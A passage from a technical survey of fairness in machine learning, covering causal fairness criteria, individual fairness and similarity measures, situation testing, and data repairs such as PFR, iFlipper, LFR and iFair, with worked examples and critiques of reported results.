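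They compare sex to religion. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than effects of it. One Catholic can stop attending Mass and still be Catholic, but if every Catholic attended synagogue on Saturdays instead, the meaning of "Catholic" would change. A modular graph implies that the meaning would stay the same, along with all of Catholicism's other effects.

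In the Berkeley case, the graph has separate nodes for sex and choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association between mathematics and men is part of what sex means in our society. If so, we can't subtract the influence of department and call the remainder the effect of sex alone. They propose diagrams that show what makes up a social category, so that people can debate which ways of acting on it are wrong.

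Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, holds that we can reason about an intervention even if nobody could carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, however, argue that changing the category's other features would turn it into a different category, so the difficulty isn't a practical one.

Another reply is to replace sex or race with a decision-maker's perception of it. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* gives the example of changing the name on a job application. This makes the direct effect on an employer's decision easier to define, but it doesn't show how sex shaped the applicant's education or career. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also think most interpretations of such experiments rest on the same mistake about social categories.

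The objection weakens the causal interpretation of the repair more than the repair itself. Anyone can change the entry in a classifier's sex column and see whether the decision changes, and the independence condition refers only to recorded data. But the user still has to decide whether department is an admissible attribute, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give a reason to doubt that the user can do this without also deciding what sex is.

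### Do causal criteria make everyone worse off?

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* criticizes causal criteria for the policies they lead to. It considers a college with a limited number of places and decision-makers who value both graduations and diversity. They may disagree about how much diversity matters, but they agree on how to rank applicants within each racial group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if every decision-maker prefers the same alternative to it. The paper proves that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of several causal criteria is strongly Pareto dominated.

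| Criterion | What it requires of the college | Does the theorem cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalized odds | Equal admission rates across races among people who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not | Yes |
| Conditional principal fairness | Equal rates among people with the same prospects if admitted, the same prospects if rejected, and the same chosen attributes | Yes |
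| Path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness | The same admission rate if race changed along the disallowed paths | Yes |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among people rejected, an equal share in each race who would have graduated if admitted | No, although a separate result covers some common cases |
| Justifiable fairness | No effect of race once the admissible attributes, with or without others, are fixed | Not considered |

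The proof starts from the fact that an efficient policy ranks the applicants within each group and admits everyone above a cutoff, which can differ between groups. Suppose there are two groups and the college must satisfy counterfactual equalized odds. The number of places and the requirement for applicants who would graduate are enough to determine both cutoffs. It would be a coincidence if those cutoffs also satisfied the requirement for applicants who would not graduate. A similar result holds for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem isn't unique to causal criteria.

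Counterfactual fairness can even lead to admission by lottery. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, where the college sees only race and a test score that race influences, the best policy that satisfies the criterion gives everyone the same chance of admission. The applicant with the highest chance must have the same chance as the average of the people they might have been in another racial group. None of these people can have a higher chance than that applicant, so all of them must have the same chance. If changing someone's race could lead to any test score, this reasoning extends to every applicant. If changing race always shifted the score by the same amount, the college could instead adjust each group's cutoff by that amount.

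Justifiable fairness would also lead to a lottery here if the user treated the score as inadmissible. If the score is admissible, the college can use one cutoff for everyone. Suppose the chance of graduating rises with the score in both groups. If applicants from the disadvantaged group are more likely to graduate than others with the same score, the single cutoff is dominated, because admitting more of them would increase both graduations and diversity. If they are less likely to, admitting more of them would increase diversity but reduce graduations, so the cutoff is not dominated. The theorem therefore can't extend to justifiable fairness in general.

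People who value fair treatment for its own sake can also reject the theorem's standard. It counts only graduations and diversity, so it leaves out the view that race shouldn't influence admission even when the influence improves both. It also treats graduation as a reliable measure of success, although discrimination at the college could affect who graduates. The efficient alternatives may also need a different cutoff for each racial group, which US law forbids for employment tests.

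## Who counts as similar to whom?

Individual fairness requires somebody to judge how similar any two people are for a particular decision. It does not require a causal graph or a list of admissible attributes.

### Treatment and distance

Dwork and colleagues express individual fairness as a limit that applies to every pair of people, x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M(x) lists the chance of each possible outcome for person x, and D measures how much two such lists differ. The similarity measure, d, is a distance that is 0 for people who are exactly alike for this decision and grows as they become less alike. Under the formula, the difference in two people's treatment can be at most the distance between them.

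If a lender can only approve or reject, D can be the difference between two people's chances of approval. Suppose Ana has an 80% chance and Ben a 65% chance, so D is 0.15. If the distance between them is 0.05, the lender treats them too differently. It could comply by, for example, raising Ben's chance to 75% or lowering Ana's to 70%. If the distance is 0.3, the lender already complies. It could also give them the same chance, because the rule never requires different treatment.

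The chances matter because a strict yes-or-no classifier makes D either 0 or 1, so any two people less than 1 apart would need the same decision. Suppose a lender looks only at credit scores, and every 10 points count as a distance of 0.05. Applicants with scores of 600 and 610 need the same decision, as do those with 610 and 620, and so on up the scale. To treat good and bad risks differently, the lender has to raise the chance of approval gradually, over at least 200 points, from certain rejection to certain approval. Decisions for applicants in between are partly random. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) notes that critics of a similar principle in law object that it rules out sharp cutoffs such as a minimum driving age.

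A difference in chances can also understate unequal treatment when the outcome is rare. If an advertiser shows a job ad to 2% of one kind of person and 1% of another, D is 0.01, although the first kind is twice as likely to see the ad. Dwork and colleagues propose an alternative that uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two chances. In this example, that logarithm is about 0.69.

Many classifiers can satisfy the rule, including one that treats everybody identically. Dwork and colleagues use linear programming to find the one that minimizes the decision-maker's expected loss. They want the similarity measure to be public and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization propose it. They acknowledge that one of the most challenging parts of their approach is justifying the assumption that such a measure is available.

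### From distances to neighbours

Labels in training data are usually yes or no, so data repairs use a simpler rule. Zhang, Tae and colleagues (2023), in *iFlipper*, a repair that changes labels, give each pair of people a weight W, which is positive if they are similar and 0 otherwise. Two people might count as similar if the distance between them is below a threshold, or if one is among the other's k nearest neighbours. To evaluate a classifier, they use the consistency score:

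1 − Σ |h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ)| Wᵢⱼ / Σ Wᵢⱼ.

Here h(xᵢ) is the prediction for person i, either 0 or 1, and both sums run over all pairs. Suppose there are three similar pairs, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and only the last pair receives different predictions. The score is 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9. An earlier measure, from *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), compares each person with their k nearest neighbours and counts every neighbour equally.

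The choice between a threshold and a fixed number of neighbours affects unusual people most. With a threshold, an applicant unlike anyone else has no neighbours, so the rule does not protect them. With a fixed number, the same applicant always has neighbours, but those neighbours may not be very similar to them.

A high consistency score can be misleading. A classifier that approves everyone gets a perfect score. One that approves 90% of people at random has an expected score of 0.82, because two predictions agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time whether or not the people are similar.

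The score can also miss discrimination between groups. If men's and women's records differ enough, nearly all of a woman's nearest neighbours are women. A classifier that accepts every man and rejects every woman would then be almost perfectly consistent.

### Situation testing

Situation testing, an older method, avoids this problem by looking for neighbours in each group separately. It began as a legal tool that compares pairs of similar people who differ only in a protected attribute. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini adapted it to datasets in 2011, using a distance function they defined for the purpose, according to *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024).

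When a woman complains of discrimination, the analyst finds the k women and the k men most similar to her and compares their rejection rates. Suppose k is 15, and the lender rejected nine of the women (60%) and three of the men (20%). The gap is 40 percentage points, but with such small groups it could partly reflect chance. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is

0.40 − 1.645 × √((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 15) ≈ 0.13,

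so a gap of zero is unlikely.

In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) tried situation testing on 5,000 simulated loan applicants. The bank in the simulation applied the same rule to everyone, based only on salary and account balance, but the simulation gave women lower salaries and balances. With k = 15, situation testing flagged 55 of the 1,712 women. Because applicants with the same finances always got the same decision, these cases must come from imperfect matches. The men in the comparison groups earned $96,182 on average, and the women $94,372. With k = 250, which brings in less similar people, situation testing flagged 204 women.

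Alvarez and Ruggieri have the opposite concern, that the method finds too little discrimination, because comparing men and women with the same salary treats women's lower salaries as given. In their version, a causal model estimates what each woman's salary and balance would be if she were a man. The analyst then compares women close to her actual record with men close to her counterfactual one.

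This version flagged 288 women, including the original 55. For the other 233, the bank had rejected an average of 92% of the similar women and 99% of the men with similar finances, but only 5% of the men near the counterfactual records. Whether these women faced discrimination depends on whether salary is an admissible attribute. The correction therefore requires both a causal model and a value judgement, which individual fairness had seemed to avoid.

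### Choosing a distance

The simplest similarity measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two records. The protected attribute is left out, but the remaining columns still contain proxies for it. If women tend to have gaps in their employment history, for instance, they end up further from men with the same skills.

Who counts as similar also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose Carl is 30 and earns $40,000, Dora is 60 and earns $40,100, and Emil is 31 and earns $41,000. In years and dollars, Dora is about 104 units from Carl and Emil about 1,000, so Dora counts as more similar to Carl. If we divide ages by 10 and incomes by 10,000, Dora is 3 units away and Emil only 0.14. Analysts often divide each column by its standard deviation, but this is still a judgement, because it assumes that a typical difference in age matters as much as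 a typical difference in income.

Neighbours become less informative as the number of attributes grows. For n independent, normally distributed attributes on a common scale, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two random people is √(2/n) times its average. With two attributes, the standard deviation equals the average, so some people are much closer than others. With 200, it is a tenth of the average, and a person's nearest neighbour is not much closer than someone chosen at random. Correlated attributes weaken this effect because they behave like a smaller number of independent ones.

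An algorithm can learn how much each attribute should count. Zemel and colleagues give each attribute a weight and let the weights differ between groups, so that economics grades might matter more in one community and sport in another. Their algorithm chooses weights that help predict the labels while preserving information and hiding group membership. If the labels are prejudiced, that prejudice helps determine who counts as similar. A later method, *iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018), learns without labels but still relies on distances between the recorded attributes.

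Other researchers start from human judgement. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) approximates a distance by asking an expert a limited number of questions, and assumes that the expert is free of explicit bias. The methods in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) can learn from hand-picked groups of similar examples.

In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked 20 Americans who had served on a jury to each rate how likely 200 defendants were to reoffend. Algorithms then learned distances that placed defendants with similar ratings close together. The learned distances predicted new ratings only slightly better than Euclidean distance did, but they were much better at identifying which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's.

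When Wang and colleagues instead learned a distance from the COMPAS scores, it got 29% to 39% of such comparisons wrong, only slightly better than the 31% to 40% for Euclidean distance. Guessing would get 50% wrong. A distance based on predicted risk also doesn't settle who deserves the same treatment, because the participants disagreed about what should follow from a rating. One would have granted bail to 96% of the defendants they considered likely to reoffend, and another to none of theirs.

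### Pairwise Fair Representations

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, argue that people find it hard to put a number on similarity but easier to say whether two people are equally deserving. Their method, PFR, records such judgements in a fairness graph, which links pairs who should receive similar treatment. PFR doesn't require a judgement about every pair.

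If people are easy to compare, judges can decide which pairs are similar or sort individuals into classes of equal merit. If people are hard to compare, judges rank each group separately, and the analyst links people who place equally high in their own groups' rankings. For example, successful researchers in machine learning tend to have more citations than those in programming languages, so a recruiter could rank each field separately and link the top tenth of one to the top tenth of the other.

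This resembles the disparate impact remover, which also matches people by their rank within a group. It assumes that equally ranked members of different groups are equally deserving. If every linked pair received the same decision, the groups' acceptance rates would be about equal, so the graph builds in a form of demographic parity.

PFR then replaces each person's attributes, x, with a shorter list of numbers, z, in three steps:

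1. Link each person to their nearest neighbours in the original data, without using the protected attribute. Closer neighbours get larger weights, W(X).
2. Link the pairs in the fairness graph, with weights W(F).
3. Choose the new numbers to minimize

(1 − γ) Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² Wᵢⱼ(X) + γ Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² Wᵢⱼ(F).

The first sum penalizes separating people with similar records, and the second penalizes separating people linked in the graph as equally deserving. The user sets the graph's weight with γ, which lies between 0 and 1. Each coordinate of the new representation, z = Vᵀx, is a weighted sum of the old attributes, and the condition VᵀV = I prevents the method from mapping everyone to the same point.

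This problem has an exact solution. The columns of V are the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of a matrix built from the data and the two sets of links. They are the directions in the data along which linked people differ least. Suppose linked applicants always have the same school grades but test scores 100 points apart. A representation based only on grades would bring each pair together but lose any other information in the test scores. The analyst can apply the same V to new applicants' attributes without needing human judgements about them.

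Lahoti and colleagues tested PFR on three datasets and trained an ordinary classifier on each new representation.

| Dataset | Records | Who is linked | Basis for the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated graduate admissions | 1,000 applicants | Applicants at the same level of predicted success within their own group | Two prediction models, one for each group |
| Crime & Communities | 1,993 US neighbourhoods | Neighbourhoods with the same safety rating | Residents' online reviews of about 1,500 neighbourhoods |
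| COMPAS | 8,803 defendants | Defendants at the same level of risk within their own racial group | COMPAS risk scores |

In the simulation, one group's test scores were inflated relative to its ability. The graph corrected for this, and PFR predicted success better than the original data did. On Crime & Communities, where the task was to predict which neighbourhoods were violent, the graph conflicted with the labels. PFR's predictions were more consistent for linked neighbourhoods, but they were less accurate, and less consistent for neighbourhoods with similar records. On COMPAS, PFR's accuracy and its consistency on the graph were similar to those of the other learned representations.

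Fairly few judgements were enough. In the simulation, linking information for 600 of the 360,000 possible pairs gave a consistency score of 90% on the graph. On Crime & Communities, using ratings for a tenth of the training data gave 59%, compared with 68% when using ratings for all of it.

These results are weaker evidence about human judgement than the method's motivation suggests, because nobody compared two individuals in any of the experiments. Residents rated their own neighbourhoods, and the COMPAS links came from a commercial algorithm. The comparison with other methods may also favour PFR. Lahoti and colleagues gave those methods the same judgements as extra columns in the training data, but the test data lacked these columns, so a classifier that had learned to rely on them would do badly.

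Lahoti and colleagues also report that PFR nearly equalized both error rates and the rate of positive predictions between groups. On Crime & Communities, an accurate classifier couldn't come close to this, because 35% of neighbourhoods were violent in one group and 86% in the other. If a classifier flagged 75% of violent neighbourhoods and 25% of the rest in each group, its rate of positive predictions would differ between the groups by about 26 percentage points.

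### How much does the similarity measure decide?

Fleisher argues that individual fairness is a useful tool but can't define fairness. One reason is that a decision-maker can follow the rule of treating similar people alike and still treat them badly. A college that rejects every applicant satisfies the rule, as does a risk-scoring system that raises everyone's score for no reason. Relabeling everyone in the training data as rejected would also satisfy it, so a data repair also needs a reason to keep most labels as they are.

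A defender could reply that the treatment in these cases is wrong but not unfair, because nobody does worse than anyone else. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, by Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, fits this reply because it holds that fairness criteria should rest on comparisons between people. Fleisher responds that a qualified applicant at such a college could reasonably complain of unfairness. He adds that even if the complaint is about something other than fairness, a criterion that permits such treatment shouldn't have priority over other criteria.

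Fleisher also warns that human judges may share biases. Averaging many judgements reduces random errors, but if most judges underrate Black applicants, the average does too. Ranking each group separately, as PFR allows, is a partial remedy, since underrating everyone in a group by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. It doesn't help if judges are biased against only some members of a group, such as mothers among women. Fleisher recommends also checking the results against group parity, which can reveal biases that appear only in the aggregate.

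His most important objection is that a similarity measure presupposes a view of what is fair. He imagines two universities that both take race into account. One favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The other treats a Black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, because Black applicants have had less access to test preparation. Each university can satisfy individual fairness under a suitable distance, and the definition does not determine which distance is right. Zemel and colleagues had similarly argued that the approach to some extent reduces the problem of fairness to finding a fair distance.

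This objection defeats individual fairness as a definition, but not as a method. Fleisher accepts that a similarity measure could usefully combine moral judgements people have already made, and the measure could then identify decisions that conflict with them. A causal repair also depends on a prior judgement, but its list of admissible attributes is easier to inspect than a similarity measure. Few people could tell what a weighted distance over 400 columns implies about two applicants.

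Finally, Fleisher argues that some values can't be measured on a single scale. An admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then raises her SAT score from 1300 to 1320, which improves her application, but the committee still can't choose. Suppose we measure each applicant's distance from an ideal one. If being unable to choose means that the distances are equal, Bridget's distance must equal Claire's both before and after the new score. But the new score brought Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances can meet both conditions.

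Links between pairs avoid this contradiction, because a judge can link Bridget to both versions of Claire without giving any distances. *Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness* uses pairs chosen by judges and doesn't assume that they fit any distance. But links can form chains: if a 20-point difference never matters, ten links connect an applicant with a score of 1300 to one with 1500, and perfect consistency would require the same decision for both. A repair therefore has to either leave some linked pairs with different labels or treat very different people alike.

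## How does a repair make nearest neighbours agree?

iFlipper, the label repair by Zhang and colleagues, leaves some similar pairs with different labels and lets the user limit how many. It takes a similarity measure as given and changes only the labels, so new applicants' records need no transformation before the classifier uses them.

### Counting violations

iFlipper treats the training data as a graph with one node per person and an edge between any two people who count as similar. Unlike the arrows in a causal graph, these edges have no direction and show only resemblance. Each edge has a weight, Wᵢⱼ, which is larger for more similar pairs.

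A violation is an edge between two people with different labels, and the total error is the sum of the weights of all such edges. The user sets a limit, m, on the total error. iFlipper then looks for the smallest number of label changes, or flips, that meets the limit. If yᵢ′ is person i's old label and yᵢ the new one, the task is to

minimize Σ |yᵢ − yᵢ′| subject to Σ Wᵢⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ m,

where every new label is 0 or 1 and the second sum runs over all similar pairs. Minimizing the flips rules out the trivial repair of relabelling everyone as rejected.

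A greedy repair repeatedly flips whichever label reduces the total error most, but it can get stuck. Suppose four applicants form a chain in which each is similar to the next, and a firm hired the first two and rejected the last two. The only violation is between the second and third applicants. Flipping either of their labels moves the violation along the chain, so no single flip helps, although flipping the first two labels together would remove it. On the Adult data, the greedy method reduced the total error from 65,743 to 4,576 before getting stuck.

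Zhang and colleagues correctly state that finding the fewest flips is NP-hard, but their proof has a gap. It starts from the problem of separating two nodes of a graph by cutting at most k edges, which standard algorithms solve quickly. A different argument supports their conclusion. Suppose each applicant in a rejected group is similar to d others in the group and to d hired people outside it, whose labels would take too many flips to change. Flipping k of the rejected applicants removes dk violations with outsiders, but creates one for every similar pair in which only one applicant is flipped. The total number of violations is lowest when the k applicants are all similar to each other. We could therefore use an algorithm that always found the fewest flips to decide whether such a set exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

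### From fractions back to labels

iFlipper gets around this difficulty by first allowing labels between 0 and 1. Changing a label from 1 to 0.5 then counts as half a flip, and an edge between 0.5 and 0 counts as half a violation. This turns the task into a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently even with many variables. The remaining work is to turn the fractions back into real labels without exceeding the limit.

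Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of four people, whom we can treat as job applicants. The firm hired applicants 1 and 4 (label 1) and rejected applicants 2 and 3 (label 0). Each hired applicant is similar to both rejected ones, all weights are 1, and m is 2.

| | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 | Applicant 4 | Total error | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
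| Linear program | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary rounding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Adaptive rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reverse greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Solve the linear program.** In the solution shown, applicants 1 and 4 both get 0.5. Two half flips make one flip, and four half violations make a total error of 2.
2. **Reduce the fractions to a single value, α.** The software might instead give applicant 1 a label of 0.1 and applicant 4 a label of 0.9, which also costs one flip and leaves a total error of 2. Raising one label and lowering the other by the same amount keeps the number of flips constant. The total error changes at a steady rate, so at least one of the two directions doesn't increase it. The algorithm moves the labels in that direction until they meet, or until one reaches 0, 1 or a neighbour's label. Here they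 meet at 0.5.
3. **Round α to 0 or 1 for everyone who has it.** Ordinary rounding would turn 0.5 back into 1 and restore all four violations. Adaptive rounding compares the weight of the edges from α to 0 with the weight of those from α to 1, and rounds towards the heavier side. Here all four edges lead to 0.
4. **Undo unnecessary flips.** Step 3 flipped two labels and left no violations, although the limit allows a total error of 2. The reverse greedy algorithm restores whichever original label adds the least error, and repeats this while the total stays within m. Restoring applicant 1's label gives a total error of exactly 2, with one flip.

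Step 3 can't exceed the limit. Write M(a, b) for the total weight of the edges between people labelled a and people labelled b. The total error before rounding is

M(0, 1) + α M(0, α) + (1 − α) M(1, α).

This expression is linear in α, so its value at either α = 0 or α = 1 is no higher than at the current α, where it already meets the limit. Adaptive rounding picks the endpoint with the lower value, so the limit still holds after rounding.

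Zhang and colleagues also show that when α is rounded to 0, the result has at most α(N₁ − N₀) more flips than the best possible solution, where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of people at α who started with labels 1 and 0. In the example, the bound is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and step 4 removes the extra flip.

After the repair, applicant 4 is rejected and applicant 1 is accepted, although both had the same original label and resemble the same people. Rejecting applicant 1 instead would have been just as good by the method's standard. A repair can therefore treat two people in the same position differently when they don't count as similar to each other.

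Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the limit with a penalty on the total error and minimizing the penalized objective by gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps. On Adult, this couldn't reduce the total error below 34,054. The optimization method is probably the cause, because with labels of 0 and 1 the penalized version is a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly. Even those algorithms would reach only some values of the total error.

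### Changing the attributes instead

Three alternatives to iFlipper change people's attributes rather than their labels. Pairwise Fair Representations (PFR) makes the attributes of linked people more similar. Learning Fair Representations (LFR) and iFair describe each person as a blend of prototypes, which are invented typical people.

In LFR, by Zemel and colleagues, the probability that a person belongs to a prototype falls as the distance to it grows. Someone at a distance of 1 from one prototype and 2 from another would get probabilities of 73% and 27%. The algorithm chooses the prototypes to minimize a weighted sum of three errors:

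- the difference between the two groups' average probabilities, added up over all prototypes
- the difference between people's original attributes and the blends that replace them
- the error in predicting the labels from the probabilities

The first error in LFR concerns group parity. LFR addresses individual fairness only indirectly, by giving people with similar records similar probabilities. But its attribute weights can differ between groups, so two people who differ only in sex can get different probabilities.

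If the first error is zero, both groups get the same average predicted score, but a cutoff can still accept them at different rates. For example, everyone in one group might score 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1. A cutoff of 0.6 would accept nobody from the first group and half of the second.

Zemel and colleagues tested LFR on Adult, on German credit records and on data from 147,473 patients whose hospital stays they wanted to predict. Its predictions were more consistent between neighbours than those of a version of massaging and two kinds of logistic regression. However, the consistency formula printed in their paper mistakenly subtracts the sum of the neighbours' predictions instead of their average. With ten neighbours, a classifier that accepts everyone would score 0.1 and one that rejects everyone would score 1. Later work uses a corrected version.

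The new representation can also serve other tasks. When LFR was trained on Adult to predict income and its output was then used to predict age, accuracy fell by less than 7%, while the gap between the sexes fell by more than 97%. This robustness comes from changing the data a great deal. *Where to Intervene?* found that LFR made the most aggressive changes of the pre-processing methods it tested.

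Lahoti and colleagues designed iFair without a parity term and without labels. It minimizes

λ Σ ‖xᵢ − x̃ᵢ‖² + μ Σ (d(x̃ᵢ, x̃ⱼ) − d(xᵢ*, xⱼ*))²,

where xᵢ is a person's original record, x̃ᵢ the new one and xᵢ* the original without protected attributes. The first sum preserves information about each person, and the second preserves the distances between people. The user sets the balance with λ and μ.

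The iFair paper reports that its method is more consistent than LFR and predicts equally well or better, but the paper's figures only partly support this. The table shows results for logistic regression, with each method tuned for the best balance of AUC and consistency.

| Dataset | Original data: AUC | Original data: consistency | LFR: AUC | LFR: consistency | iFair: AUC | iFair: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
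| COMPAS | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Adult | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Credit | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The iFair figures are for the version that starts with almost no weight on the protected attributes. On Adult, its consistency was 0.01 higher than LFR's, but its AUC was 0.11 lower. The two methods had the same accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't show the drop in AUC.

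Unlike iFlipper, iFair also works for ranking. Lahoti and colleagues applied it to 57 searches on Xing, a German job site. In one search, two candidates with similar qualifications appeared in 5th and 30th place. iFair raised the consistency of the candidates' scores from 0.93 to 1.00, but its rankings put about a fifth of all pairs of candidates in the wrong order. The correct order came from a weighted sum of work experience, education and profile views, so iFair changed a ranking that already did not use sex.

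### How iFlipper performed

Zhang and colleagues compared iFlipper with LFR, iFair and PFR on Adult, COMPAS and Credit. They measured similarity by Euclidean distance, excluding the protected attribute (sex for Adult and COMPAS, age for Credit). They tried two rules for drawing edges, one based on the 20 nearest neighbours and the other on a fixed distance. They repaired only the training data and averaged the results over five trials.

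A method can gain accuracy by giving up consistency, so each method was also tuned to reach about the same consistency score on separate validation data. The table shows accuracy on the Adult dataset with the nearest-neighbour rule.

| Classifier | Consistency score | iFlipper | PFR | LFR | iFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.94 | 84.4% | 82.6% | 81.5% | 79.7% |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 85.1% | 80.8% | 82.7% | 82.0% |
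| Neural network | 0.90 | 84.8% | 84.4% | 80.6% | 80.5% |

iFlipper was the most accurate in every row, although its lead over PFR with a neural network was only 0.4 points. With the fixed-distance rule, it led the best rival by 1.6 to 2.3 points. These differences are larger than they look, because a classifier that gives nearly everyone on Adult the same prediction is already about 76% accurate. iFlipper also did best on COMPAS and Credit, but less clearly on Credit, where the small dataset made the results more variable.

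The main comparison excludes two other datasets because logistic regression already had consistency scores of 0.997 and 0.986 on them. The paper calls these datasets inherently fair, but a classifier that gives almost everyone the same prediction would score just as well. The main comparison therefore covers only data with many violations to remove.

A separate test on Adult combined iFlipper with SenSR, a training method meant to make a classifier less sensitive to changes in sex, race and related attributes. This test measured similarity using only attributes uncorrelated with sex and race. The last column shows how often predictions stay the same when only sex and race change.

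| Method | Accuracy | Consistency score | Same prediction after changing sex and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 85.5% | 0.917 | 0.919 |
| iFlipper | 85.3% | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| SenSR | 83.6% | 0.953 | 0.990 |
| Both | 82.9% | 0.960 | 0.992 |

iFlipper removed almost half of the inconsistency between similar people at a cost of 0.2 points of accuracy. But it barely reduced the classifier's sensitivity to sex and race, which SenSR almost eliminated. A user who cares about that needs more than a high consistency score.

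iFlipper took 140 seconds on average to repair Adult with the nearest-neighbour rule, compared with 16 for PFR and 700 for LFR. iFair took almost six hours, even on a reduced sample. With the fixed-distance rule, iFlipper took 685 seconds. Solving the linear program takes most of iFlipper's time, and the total grows roughly with the square of the number of records.

Wu and Luo, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2023 Paper*, reran the code that Zhang and colleagues supplied. They closely reproduced the comparisons of accuracy and consistency, the growth in running time and the tests of iFlipper's separate steps. The results they list don't include the test with SenSR. They report only minor problems, such as installing the right version of a solver and a difference in the scale of some graphs. The rerun confirms that the code produces those published results, but not that iFlipper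 would do as well on new data or with another similarity measure.

### Adding comparable records

A third kind of repair adds synthetic records to the training data. In *Learning Antidote Data to Individual Unfairness*, Li, Xia and Liu (2022) call two people comparable if they have the same label and differ in at most a set number of categorical attributes, such as occupation, and by at most a set amount in each numerical attribute. Their protected attributes can differ in any way. For each person in the data, the method generates comparable records with different protected attributes and gives them the person's label.

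The invented example from the section on causal repairs shows why this can help. The firm hired four of five men and two of five women. If we add a twin of the opposite sex with the same label for each applicant, the data contain six hired and four rejected people of each sex. Both hiring rates are then 60%, the same as after independent coupling.

Exact twins can be unrealistic, because other attributes vary with the protected one. If age is the protected attribute, changing it alone could produce a record of a ten-year-old with a doctorate. Li and colleagues therefore train two neural networks against each other. One generates records, and the other is trained to distinguish them from comparable real ones. A final filter discards any generated records that don't meet the definition.

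They tested the method on five datasets. On Adult, they trained a neural network and measured how far apart its scores were for comparable people with a favourable label. The average gap was 33.2 points out of 100, and deleting the protected attributes reduced it only to 32.9. Adding antidote records equal to 44.5% of the original data reduced it to 26.1, while AUC fell from 0.882 to 0.880. Adding five times as many randomly altered records as there were original records reduced the gap only to 27.9.

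Using the antidote records during training worked better still. At each step, the algorithm picked the comparable record on which the classifier currently did worst, and learned from that record as well as the original. This reduced the gap to 17.5 points, but the user has to change the training procedure.

These results are hard to compare with iFlipper's because Li and colleagues treat two people as "comparable" only if they have the same label. Their evaluation therefore excludes every pair of similar people in which one was hired and the other rejected, such as a man a manager hired and a similar woman the manager rejected. iFlipper counts exactly those pairs as violations.

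### Newer methods

Much of the recent work on individual fairness changes the training process or the predictions instead of the data. An earlier paper, *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (Petersen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), smooths a trained classifier's predictions over a graph of similar people. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) describes two later trends, one toward better measures than simple consistency and the other toward training methods with mathematical guarantees.

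*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) belongs to the second trend. It starts with a provably fair neural network and updates it only in ways that preserve fairness, so the guarantee covers every possible input. Repairing labels can't guarantee this, because the user's learning algorithm may still produce a classifier that gives different predictions for similar people whose labels agree.

*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) scores each person separately, rather than the dataset as a whole. The score is the difference between the person's prediction and the average prediction of their neighbours, with closer neighbours counting more. During training, a penalty on the squared scores pushes each person's prediction towards their neighbours' average.

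A score of zero can be misleading in two ways. Someone without neighbours always gets zero, because the average contains only their own prediction. Differences can also cancel out. If a person's predicted chance is 50% and two equally close neighbours have 0% and 100%, the score is zero although both neighbours are 50 points away. AIF360, IBM's widely used fairness toolkit, also compares each person with the average of their neighbours. For yes-or-no predictions, comparing with the average gives the same result as comparing with each neighbour, so differences can cancel out only when the predictions are probabilities.

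When the similarity of some pairs of people is unknown, iFlipper can either ignore those pairs or estimate their similarity from the known pairs. *FairExpand* (2025) addresses the same problem for models that learn from networks of connected people.

A newer use of label flipping is to test whether biased labels could have affected a particular person's outcome. The method in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) estimates which training labels most influence that person's prediction, flips a limited number of them and retrains the model. If the prediction changes, the original decision may have depended on biased labels. Unlike a repair, this test doesn't require identifying which labels are biased.

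### What the consistency score misses

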